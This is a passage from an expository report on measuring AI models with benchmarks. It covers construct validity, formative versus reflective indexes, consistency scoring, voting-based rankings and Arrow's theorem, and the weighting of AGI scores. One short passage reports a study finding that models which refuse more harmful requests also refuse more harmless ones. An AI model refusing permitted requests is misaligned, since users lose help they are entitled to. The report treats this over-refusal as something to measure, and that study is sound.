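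Lin describes an experiment in which a measure of moral preferences fails on all three accounts. Language models had seemed to share human preferences in moral dilemmas, such as a preference for saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences. The measure fails on Borsboom's account because the labels caused part of the score. It fails on Messick and Kane's because the evidence supports a conclusion about what a model picks under certain labels, but not about its moral views. On the network account, answers to two versions of the same dilemma should agree, and many didn't.

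The accounts differ even when a test's results match the theory behind it. If a model's answers to moral dilemmas showed all the correlations that a theory of moral judgement predicts, Cronbach and Meehl would have good evidence that the test is valid. Borsboom would still want to know whether the model has moral preferences that produce the answers.

### Networks or causes in language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account, largely by criticizing the other two. Borsboom's account requires reasoning to be an internal attribute of the model. The best evidence for this would come from interpretability research, which studies the mechanisms inside models, but Freiesleben notes that it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding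 numbers. A strict realist would have to conclude that nobody can measure reasoning in language models. Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

A realist could fall back on defining a capability as the behaviour itself. Freiesleben replies that one kind of behaviour doesn't usually cause another, so this definition leaves only a pattern of correlations, which is what a network describes. Messick and Kane avoid the question of whether capabilities exist, but they give researchers little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane accepted that theoretical constructs typically need a network.

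Freiesleben wants researchers to choose a network before they write any questions. One candidate is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. A researcher would build a benchmark for each task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing sequences or solving syllogisms, and combine the results with weights. The researcher would then check the combined score against the network, which might predict that reasoning rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Networks can be much richer for AI than for people, because researchers can easily run hundreds of tests on one model. Psychologists have rarely done this work themselves, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular psychological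 measures is therefore unknown.

Realists object that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", as Borsboom puts it in a line Freiesleben quotes. A network can give a word meaning without guaranteeing that the word refers to anything. Freiesleben answers that a real ability would produce correlations among its effects, so a good fit with the network is at least a necessary condition for the ability to exist. Even if there is no such ability, a good fit gives some reason to use the word.

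Under this answer, a good fit is not sufficient. That is a serious concession for AI models, because the general factor makes almost any two ability benchmarks correlate positively, so a prediction that reasoning rises with working memory is easy to meet. Predictions of no relation are harder tests, and a network borrowed from human psychology might well fail them. For example, a written test of emotional intelligence would probably correlate with reasoning among models of different sizes and ages. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first but also allows changes to the network, and a researcher who can revise either one can keep almost any name for a score.

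Borsboom's account suggests a more decisive experiment, in which researchers alter the supposed mechanism of reasoning inside a model and see whether only its reasoning scores change. This is much easier to attempt with AI models than with people, but researchers first have to find such a mechanism. Until then, a network that keeps making correct predictions may be enough to forecast a model's results on similar tasks, but understanding causes matters more for predicting what the model will do in very unfamiliar conditions.

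### Reflective and formative measures

The requirement that an ability cause the scores makes sense for some measures but not for others. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, distinguish two kinds. In a reflective measure, the construct produces the scores, as abilities do in the factor models of Kearns and others. In a formative measure, the calculation runs the other way, and the scores define the construct η:

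η = Σⱼ γⱼ yⱼ

where γⱼ is the weight of score yⱼ. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give the Apgar score for newborn babies as an example. A doctor or midwife rates heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, and adds up the five ratings. The signs don't need to correlate for the total to be useful.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is formative, because the firm picks the evaluations and sets their weights. It includes a measure of whether a model avoids guessing, which has no obvious common cause with writing code. Epoch AI's index uses a reflective formula, in which a model's expected score on every benchmark depends on a single capability number.

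But using this formula doesn't show that a score measures a single ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, also fits a model with one capability number per AI model. It describes that number as "an aggregator of characteristics" and doesn't claim that a single ability causes the scores. Its method also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, so two models with identical scores could get different capability numbers. That is reasonable for tracking prices across a market, but a buyer choosing between those two models might not want it.

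The distinction matters most when somebody adds or drops a benchmark. If an index is reflective, its benchmarks are interchangeable signs of one ability, and more of them simply make the estimate more precise. For K equally good benchmarks that all correlate at r, the share of the average's variance that comes from what they have in common is

Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

With r = 0.7, this share is 0.959 for ten benchmarks and 0.955 for nine, so it hardly matters if one drops out.

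In a formative index, adding or dropping a benchmark changes what the index means. Suppose that model P scores 80 in coding and 50 in science, while model Q scores 60 and 66. P leads on average, 65 to 63. If the index adds a video test on which P scores 40 and Q scores 70, Q leads by about 65 to 57. On a reflective reading, this reversal suggests that the video test depends on a different ability, or that the earlier estimates were poor. On a formative reading, the reversal is not a problem, because the new index measures something different and P's lower score doesn't mean that P has become worse.

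Current composite indexes are probably formative measures, defined by the tests they include, whose parts happen to correlate strongly. Their makers include tests of coding and office work because customers care about them, and the evidence for a single underlying ability is inconclusive. Because the parts correlate strongly, most changes to the list of tests will not alter the ranking of very unequal models. The rankings of closely matched or specialised models depend much more on which tests the makers include.

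### Two traits measured by two methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to check whether tests measure what their names suggest. Test scores depend on both the trait being tested and the method used, such as multiple choice. The check therefore requires agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait (convergent evidence) and weaker agreement between measures of different traits (discriminant evidence).

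The following invented correlations are for two traits, reasoning and knowledge, in a large group of AI models. Two methods measure these traits, multiple choice and written answers marked by an AI judge.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.50 | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

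The two reasoning tests use different methods but correlate at 0.70, as do the two knowledge tests. This is convergent evidence. The correlation is lower between tests that share only a method (0.50) and between tests that share neither trait nor method (0.30), which is discriminant evidence.

This table could arise, for example, if 30% of the variance in each test came from general ability, 40% from the trait, 20% from the method and 10% from noise, all independent of one another. Tests of the same trait by different methods share general ability and the trait, so they correlate at 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. Tests of different traits by the same method share general ability and the method, so they correlate at 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Tests that differ in both share only general ability, so they correlate at 0.30.

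A researcher with only the two reasoning tests would see a correlation of 0.70 but could not tell how much of it came from reasoning and how much from general ability. With only the two multiple-choice tests, the researcher could not separate general ability from skill at multiple choice. Separating all these parts requires all four tests, which is why both kinds of evidence require several measures.

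Real tests often do much worse. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may have been rating their overall impression of each child.

Needing several measures doesn't justify sorting AI models into families, because a researcher needs several even to validate a single score for reasoning. A table of correlations like this one can justify reporting reasoning and knowledge separately in a profile, but it can't show whether the models fall into distinct groups. Forty models spread evenly over reasoning and knowledge could produce the same six correlations as forty models in a few tight clusters.

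### Reasoning, knowledge and bias in 53 models

Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by the concept each benchmark's creators said it measured.

Desai and colleagues found reasoning and knowledge hard to tell apart. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. The researchers also tried to predict whether individual answers would be correct, using either one ability for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Using separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.011 when the pair had one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark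 and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning, so separating reasoning from knowledge helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks. However, the researchers didn't first remove the general dimension, which could be masking a smaller difference between the two abilities.

The method of scoring affected the correlations between benchmarks more than the concept being tested did. Benchmarks that used an AI judge mostly clustered together, whatever their subject. In a regression on these correlations, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138).

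Some benchmarks also seem to be misnamed. BBQ, a test of social bias, is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. One question says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning and wrongly report that it had become less biased.

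The best evidence that scores measure different abilities came from conduct. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and using separate abilities instead of one improved the AUC by 0.062 for these pairs, more than for any other combination of concepts. Two scores are clearly better than one here, because a model can be too cautious or too permissive.

Other measures of conduct converged poorly. Benchmarks of bias, and even of refusal, often had correlations near or below zero with other benchmarks of the same name. Desai and colleagues do not call these benchmarks badly made, since a concept like bias may have many unrelated parts. If so, an overall bias score would be formative, and its makers would have to justify their choice of parts.

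Different kinds of validity evidence can also conflict. *One Capability or Many* (2026) compares factor analysis with a test of how well other benchmarks predict a missing one, and reports that the two methods disagree about economic benchmarks. A benchmark's place in a factor analysis therefore isn't enough to determine how useful it is for prediction.

### How developers choose and justify benchmarks

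Most benchmark creators do not collect this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar things, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

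Benchmark creators often chose questions for convenience. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, they used only datasets that were easy to get, and for another 27.0% they used such datasets in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so AIME results wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

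These percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it may not represent the tests that get the most attention.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond (science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2025 (mathematics), were widely used. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities.

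Developers can't be compared on a benchmark that only one of them reports, so convergent evidence is hard to find in published results. Baack and colleagues argue that companies use benchmarks as flexible marketing tools. The inconsistent descriptions support this claim, but the counts alone do not, because developers might also be replacing tests that have become too easy or choosing tests for specialised models.

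### Average accuracy and consistency

Even when a benchmark's questions are well chosen, averaging the answers can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, such as consistency. Suppose two models both score 90%. One has a 10% chance of failing any question on each attempt, and the other always fails the same tenth of the questions. If a question counts only when a model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first model scores about 66% (0.9⁴) and the second still scores 90%.

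Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency on simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four similar questions. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

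C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. One mistake in six reduces this to 5/15, or one third. The score for a group is the product of its four questions' chances, so a model that makes one mistake in 24 answers has an average accuracy of 96% on the group but a consistency score of 33%.

The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their consistency scores averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Consistency scores are lower largely because a group fails if any one of its 16 answers is wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its accuracy of 97.8% would have given a consistency score of only about 70%. It did better because it kept failing the same few questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from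 questions that a model failed all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solved nearly every group at least once. This standard is lenient, since a model can meet it by solving one question in a group and failing the other three every time.

The scores also don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They collected nearly all of these questions before the models in the main comparison were released. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers didn't test whether people would be consistent over repeated tries.

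Consistency matters a great deal to anyone who wants to automate a task, and ranking the 18 models by consistency gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Only two neighbouring pairs change places, by less than the margin of error. But average accuracy does not show how unreliable the models are. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in accuracy and 29.4 points behind in consistency.

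Differences between models are larger when scores are split by type of task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash have similar overall consistency (49.7% and 44.7%) and are almost equal on visual questions (30.5% and 29.2%). On reasoning and language, however, Claude scores 81.5% and Gemini 48.5%. That category has only 18 groups of questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

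## Combining many measures into one ranking

A profile shows where a model is strong and weak, but publishing a leaderboard or choosing one model requires a ranking. If model A is at least as good as model B on every measure and better on at least one, A "dominates" B, and any sensible method will rank A above B. When each model leads on some measure, the order depends on how much a lead on one measure counts against a lead on another, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

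The usual way to combine measures is to average their scores. The alternative is to combine only the models' positions on each measure, as an election combines voters' preferences. Averaging requires a stronger assumption about what the scores mean, but combining positions can produce rankings that contradict themselves or change for irrelevant reasons.

### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one plank twice as long as another.

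Averages are unreliable on an ordinal scale because any relabelling that keeps the order is equally legitimate, and relabelling can change which average is higher. If model P scores 50% and 90% on two tests, and model Q scores 70% and 72%, Q has the higher average, 71 to 70. Converting each score p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is proportional to the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty in Epoch AI's S-curve, gives P the higher average, 1.10 to 0.90, although Q still leads on the first test and P on the second. The ranking changes because P's lead on the second test is smaller than Q's lead on the first in percentage points (18 against 20) but larger in log odds (1.25 against 0.85).

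Percentages are the right numbers for working out how many questions each model would get right in an equal mix of the two tests, but they are suitable for comparing ability only if every percentage point stands for the same amount of ability.

Averaging different tests requires a common unit, and the choice of unit affects how much each test counts. For example, Artificial Analysis includes a test of long office projects in its Intelligence Index. The results are Elo ratings, which come from comparing two models' work at a time and have no natural maximum. The firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, limits the result to the range from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight of 15%. A gain of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 points to a model's index score. A model would gain the same amount by guessing 30 percentage points less often when it doesn't know the answer, a measure with a weight of 5%. If the firm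 divided by 1,000 instead, the 200 Elo points would count for twice as much, with the official weights unchanged.

### Whether AI capability has equal steps

Some critics of graphs of AI progress argue that nobody has a good interval scale for AI capability. Their argument starts with exams, where a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in maths is probably better at it than one who gets 4, but not necessarily 50% better. An extra mark could reflect a slight improvement or a large one, depending on the question.

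More elaborate measures, such as Elo ratings, don't solve the problem. Elo ratings have equal steps, but those steps measure the odds of beating an opponent. A chess program that never makes an obvious mistake could win a thousand games for every one it loses without being a thousand times better at chess.

On the Epoch index, the assumed curve determines which gains count as equal. A rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models.

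Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up in 2024. Around then, developers began training models to reason at length, and researchers made many new benchmarks for that skill. If the new benchmarks separate these models more sharply than the old ones did, part of the acceleration could come from the change in benchmarks. The slopes in Epoch's formula correct for this only if all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape.

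Task length seems a more promising measure because minutes have equal steps and a true zero, but equal steps in minutes may not be equal steps in capability. METR, an evaluation group, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms gives a more believable picture, but the reason for doing so comes from an intuition about capability rather than from the data.

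The objection is serious for claims about how much better one model is than another, or how fast AI is improving. It matters less for rankings, because any change of scale that keeps the order of scores on a benchmark also keeps the same model in the lead, and a model that dominates another still dominates it. But the order of P and Q by average score did change with the scale, so anyone who accepts the objection has a reason to combine only the models' positions on each benchmark.

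### Metrics as voters

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat the models as candidates in an election and the metrics as voters. The simplest method is majority voting on each pair, in which one model beats another if it does better on more of the metrics. They applied it to results from HELM, a project that ran 23 models on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects) and recorded running time and answer length as well as accuracy. Three of the models had these results in formal logic:

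| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three metrics, so majority voting can't rank any of them first. Few buyers would care about a one-byte difference in answer length, but the same cycle can occur with any three metrics that disagree in this way.

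The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. With at least two metrics and three models, no method of turning the metrics' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
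- Weak Pareto: if every metric puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B, not on where other models stand.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single metric that the overall ranking always follows.

Majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can rank models in a cycle. Many leaderboards avoid cycles by averaging each model's rank across the metrics. This method, called the Borda count, gives the same order as the widely used "mean win rate", but it fails the independence condition.

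Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average position on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on time without moving GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although the 15 models' scores had not changed.

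Under a plain average, adding a model can't change the order of the others, because each model's average depends only on its own results. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two older language benchmarks by adding systems to a leaderboard one at a time in random order. On GLUE, which had 30 systems, new systems changed the order of earlier ones about eight times per run under the Borda count and never under the plain average. Some alternatives to averaging also moved the human baseline up by as many as 13 places in the final ranking.

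The plain average is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, which rankings leave out. It therefore relies on the assumption that those gaps are comparable across measures. Someone who rejects that assumption has to give up one of Arrow's conditions instead.

### How often the metrics conflict

Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects and changes of order like Claude's in 44. They counted a subject if they found at least one example, so the results show that these problems can arise in almost any subject, but not that they are common.

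In a broader analysis of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a ranking without cycles in 94% of cases. The metrics agreed easily in many of these cases because 38 of the 42 metric sets contained at least two near-identical versions of accuracy, which differed only in how strictly they matched the model's answer to the correct one. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, majority voting gave a ranking without cycles in 81% of cases.

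Gordienko and colleagues argue that Arrow's universal domain condition is too demanding for benchmarks, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Some patterns of rankings rule out cycles, and the best known is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric has one best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. Speed would then peak at one end, accuracy at or near the other, and value for money perhaps somewhere in the middle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. In that case, it also meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

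Three models fit on a line only if at least one of them never comes last on any metric, because the model in the middle can't come last. In the formal logic example, each model comes last once, so no line works. In the questions on human ageing, a preview version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 never came last, so it can go in the middle, and it beats each of the others by two metrics to one.

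In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This was true of 411 of the 415 combinations that used only accuracy metrics, but of only a third of those that included time or length. Many of the model sets were very small, which makes the condition easier to meet. If three metrics ranked three models at random, the rankings would be single-peaked 78% of the time in any one subject, because they fail only if each model comes last in one ranking. Larger sets of models met the condition less often, so a public leaderboard that covers dozens of models and includes measures of cost and safety would probably fail it.

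Majority voting can still produce a usable ranking when single-peakedness fails. Gordienko and colleagues also looked at 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning results. Only four met single-peakedness or one of two similar conditions, but 40 had a majority ranking without cycles. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking had cycles. For 18 of the remaining 19, majority voting gave a shortlist in which every model beat every model outside it.

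Single-peakedness is a weaker condition than assuming that models differ along a single scale from worse to better. Some metrics can rank a model in the middle of the line highest, and the line may run from cheap to accurate, with neither end being better.

### Diversity and stability

People add measures to a benchmark to capture something the existing ones miss, but the more the measures disagree, the more fragile the ranking becomes. Gordienko and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Zhang and Hardt, who used Arrow's theorem to describe this trade-off between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks.

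When models are ranked by their average position across metrics, this trade-off matters for two models, A and B, only if the metrics disagree about which is better. On any metric without ties, the gap in rank between A and B is one plus the number of models between them, so a new model widens the gap by one if it lands between them and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If every metric puts A above B, a new model can't reduce A's lead. When the metrics disagree, a new model helps B if it lands between them only on metrics where B is ahead.

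Adding one model to a ranking can change the gap between two other models' average positions by less than one place, so it can reverse their order only if they were already close. Adding several similar models can change the gap much more. On a leaderboard that uses mean win rates, a developer who enters ten variants of one model could reverse the order of two competitors' models without changing either one's scores.

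Adding a new model to a ranking based on plain average scores does not change the order of the others. But the more the measures disagree, the more that order depends on their weights. The trade-off between diverse measures and a stable ranking is therefore mild for a set of ability benchmarks whose scores mostly rise together, and much more serious for a ranking that combines ability with cost, caution or honesty.

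### Leaving some pairs unranked

Another option is to rank only the pairs in which one model dominates the other. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, do this for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. They compare three optimizers on speed and quality of results, and leave a pair unranked if one is faster but the other gives better results. This produces a partial ranking for each of eight test problems. They then identify which of these rankings are typical of the set and which are outliers, instead of merging them into one order.

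This method works well on the four invented models A to D from the start of the report, as long as it ignores tiny differences. If every difference counts, it can't rank B against D, because B is 20 points more accurate but agrees with a user's error one percentage point more often. If differences of up to two points count as ties, B dominates the other three models, and A and D both dominate C. Only A and D can't be ranked against each other, because A is more accurate but D guesses less and agrees with users' errors less often.

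Dominance, where one model leads another on every measure, becomes rarer as the number of measures grows. If ten measures were unrelated, one of two models would lead on all ten in only 1 of 512 pairs. Most benchmarks are strongly correlated, so dominance is much more common than that, especially between models of different generations. But when two leading models are released in the same month, often neither dominates the other.

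### Ten equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines scores in ten cognitive domains into one percentage, the "AGI score". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It adapts the ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and 100% signifies AGI. The table compares the paper's results for two models with an invented Model X.

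| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Model X (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
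| Total | 27 | 57 | 53 |

The web page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still had no scores for newer models in August 2026.

GPT-5 leads GPT-4 in seven domains and ties with it in the other three, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, though the weights change the size of the gap. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weights and suggests an illustrative unequal set that would give GPT-5 about 64% and GPT-4 about 30%.

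Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, since a system that excels at only a few things isn't general. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are also easier to defend when measures are strongly correlated, because the choice of weights then hardly matters. If ten standardised measures all correlate with each other at 0.7, doubling the weight of five of them produces a total that correlates at 0.998 with the equally weighted total. This defence is weaker for models with very uneven profiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI this way.

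They also warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it unable to retain anything it learned. They therefore recommend publishing the profile as well as the score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, blames the problem on the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for any weakness. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages,

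Mₚ = ((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the score in domain i as a fraction of the maximum. With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. Lower values of p penalise uneven profiles more, with the geometric mean at p = 0 (as a limit) and the harmonic mean at p = −1. On a slightly different version of its profile, GPT-5 scores 58%, 16% and 0% on these three averages. Fourati's preferred measure averages over the whole range of p from −1 to 1 and gives 24%.

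These lower figures depend on a different arbitrary choice, the floor used to replace zeros. Fourati needs a floor because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and sets it at one in a million. With that floor, the profile in the table has a geometric mean of 15%, but a floor of 1% would raise it to 39%. Fourati supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

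Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models. Under equal weights, Model X trails GPT-5 by four points because it is worse at maths, reasoning and several other things. But Model X can store new memories, and if storage had a weight of 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, it would lead by 54% to 51%. Any two models can switch places this way if each leads in at least one domain, because a large enough weight on a domain will put its leader first.

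How a designer divides the domains has a similar effect. Reynolds notes that the theory of human abilities treats memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Merging them would leave nine equally weighted domains and raise GPT-5 to 61%, while X would stay at 53%. This would double GPT-5's lead, even though both versions weight their domains equally.

Choosing between two models can require much less than a full set of weights. If the other domains share the remaining weight equally, X overtakes GPT-5 when storage has a weight of about 16%. A buyer who accepts that assumption only has to decide whether storage deserves more or less than 16%.

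## When one measure can stand in for a property

People could avoid most arguments about how to weight different measures if a single measure were a good enough guide to the property they care about. Such a measure is a proxy, and the property is its target. A hospital might use a model's score on a medical exam as a proxy for the quality of its advice to patients. The hospital could use this proxy to show which models give better advice, to predict a related property, to replace all other information about the models, or to set a goal for developers. Each use has its own condition, and a proxy can meet one without meeting the others.

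### Orders that need more than one ranking

Dominance produces only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. If differences of up to two points count as ties, A and D are the only unranked pair among the four invented models A to D. A score that ranks the models B, A, D, C agrees with every case of dominance, but it also puts A above D, even though neither dominates the other.

Giving A and D the same score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an updated version of A, called A+, guesses 50% of the time when it doesn't know the answer, instead of 60%, and is otherwise identical. A+ dominates A but is still incomparable with D, which guesses 6% of the time. If A and D have equal scores and A+ scores higher than A, then A+ must also score higher than D. Any improvement to A would break the tie, even if it left the two models incomparable.

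Two rankings can record the whole pattern: B, A+, A, D, C and B, D, A+, A, C. One model dominates another exactly when it is higher in both. The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings needed to record it in this way. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced the idea in 1941. An ordinary ranking has dimension 1, and the five models here have dimension 2.

The order dimension is never larger than the number of measures, because sorting the models by each measure, with suitable tie-breaking, gives enough rankings. It can be much smaller if many measures sort the models the same way. The following invented models need all three rankings.

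| Model | Maths | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Law specialist | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Medicine specialist | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Generalist weak at maths | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Generalist weak at law | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Generalist weak at medicine | 80 | 80 | 50 |

The generalist that is weak at maths dominates the law and medicine specialists but is incomparable with the maths specialist. To show that they are incomparable, at least one ranking must put the maths specialist above that generalist. In that ranking, the other two generalists must be higher still, because they dominate the maths specialist, and the law and medicine specialists must be below the generalist that is weak at maths. The same ranking therefore can't put the law specialist above the generalist that is weak at law, or the medicine specialist above the generalist that is weak at medicine,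 so each subject needs its own ranking. The same construction with ten subjects gives twenty models that need ten rankings.

A strong general factor doesn't guarantee an order dimension of 1. If two measures have a joint normal distribution and correlate at 0.9, they rank about 14% of pairs in opposite orders. Among 20 models there are 190 pairs, so about 27 would be incomparable, with neither model ahead on both measures. A single chance reversal is enough to raise the dimension from 1 to 2, so a dimension of 2 doesn't show how much information a single score loses. Publishing the rankings separately avoids the contradictions in Arrow's theorem, which arise only when someone combines the rankings into one.

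### Chains of correlations

People often defend a proxy by linking two correlations, but this doesn't always work. For example, exam scores might correlate with experts' ratings of a model's advice, and those ratings might correlate with patients' health, without exam scores correlating with patients' health. Good Morning America recounts an example from 2001, when the statisticians Langford, Schwertman and Owens looked at batting records of the New York Yankees. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs, but players who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs.

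A reader's comment on *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive* (Giles, 2015) gives a simpler example, in which two independent quantities both correlate with their sum. Suppose users' ratings of AI models are the sum of accuracy and friendliness, which vary equally and independently. Accuracy and friendliness each have a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings but zero with each other. A developer who used an accuracy test as a proxy for friendliness, because both correlate with the ratings, would learn nothing about friendliness.

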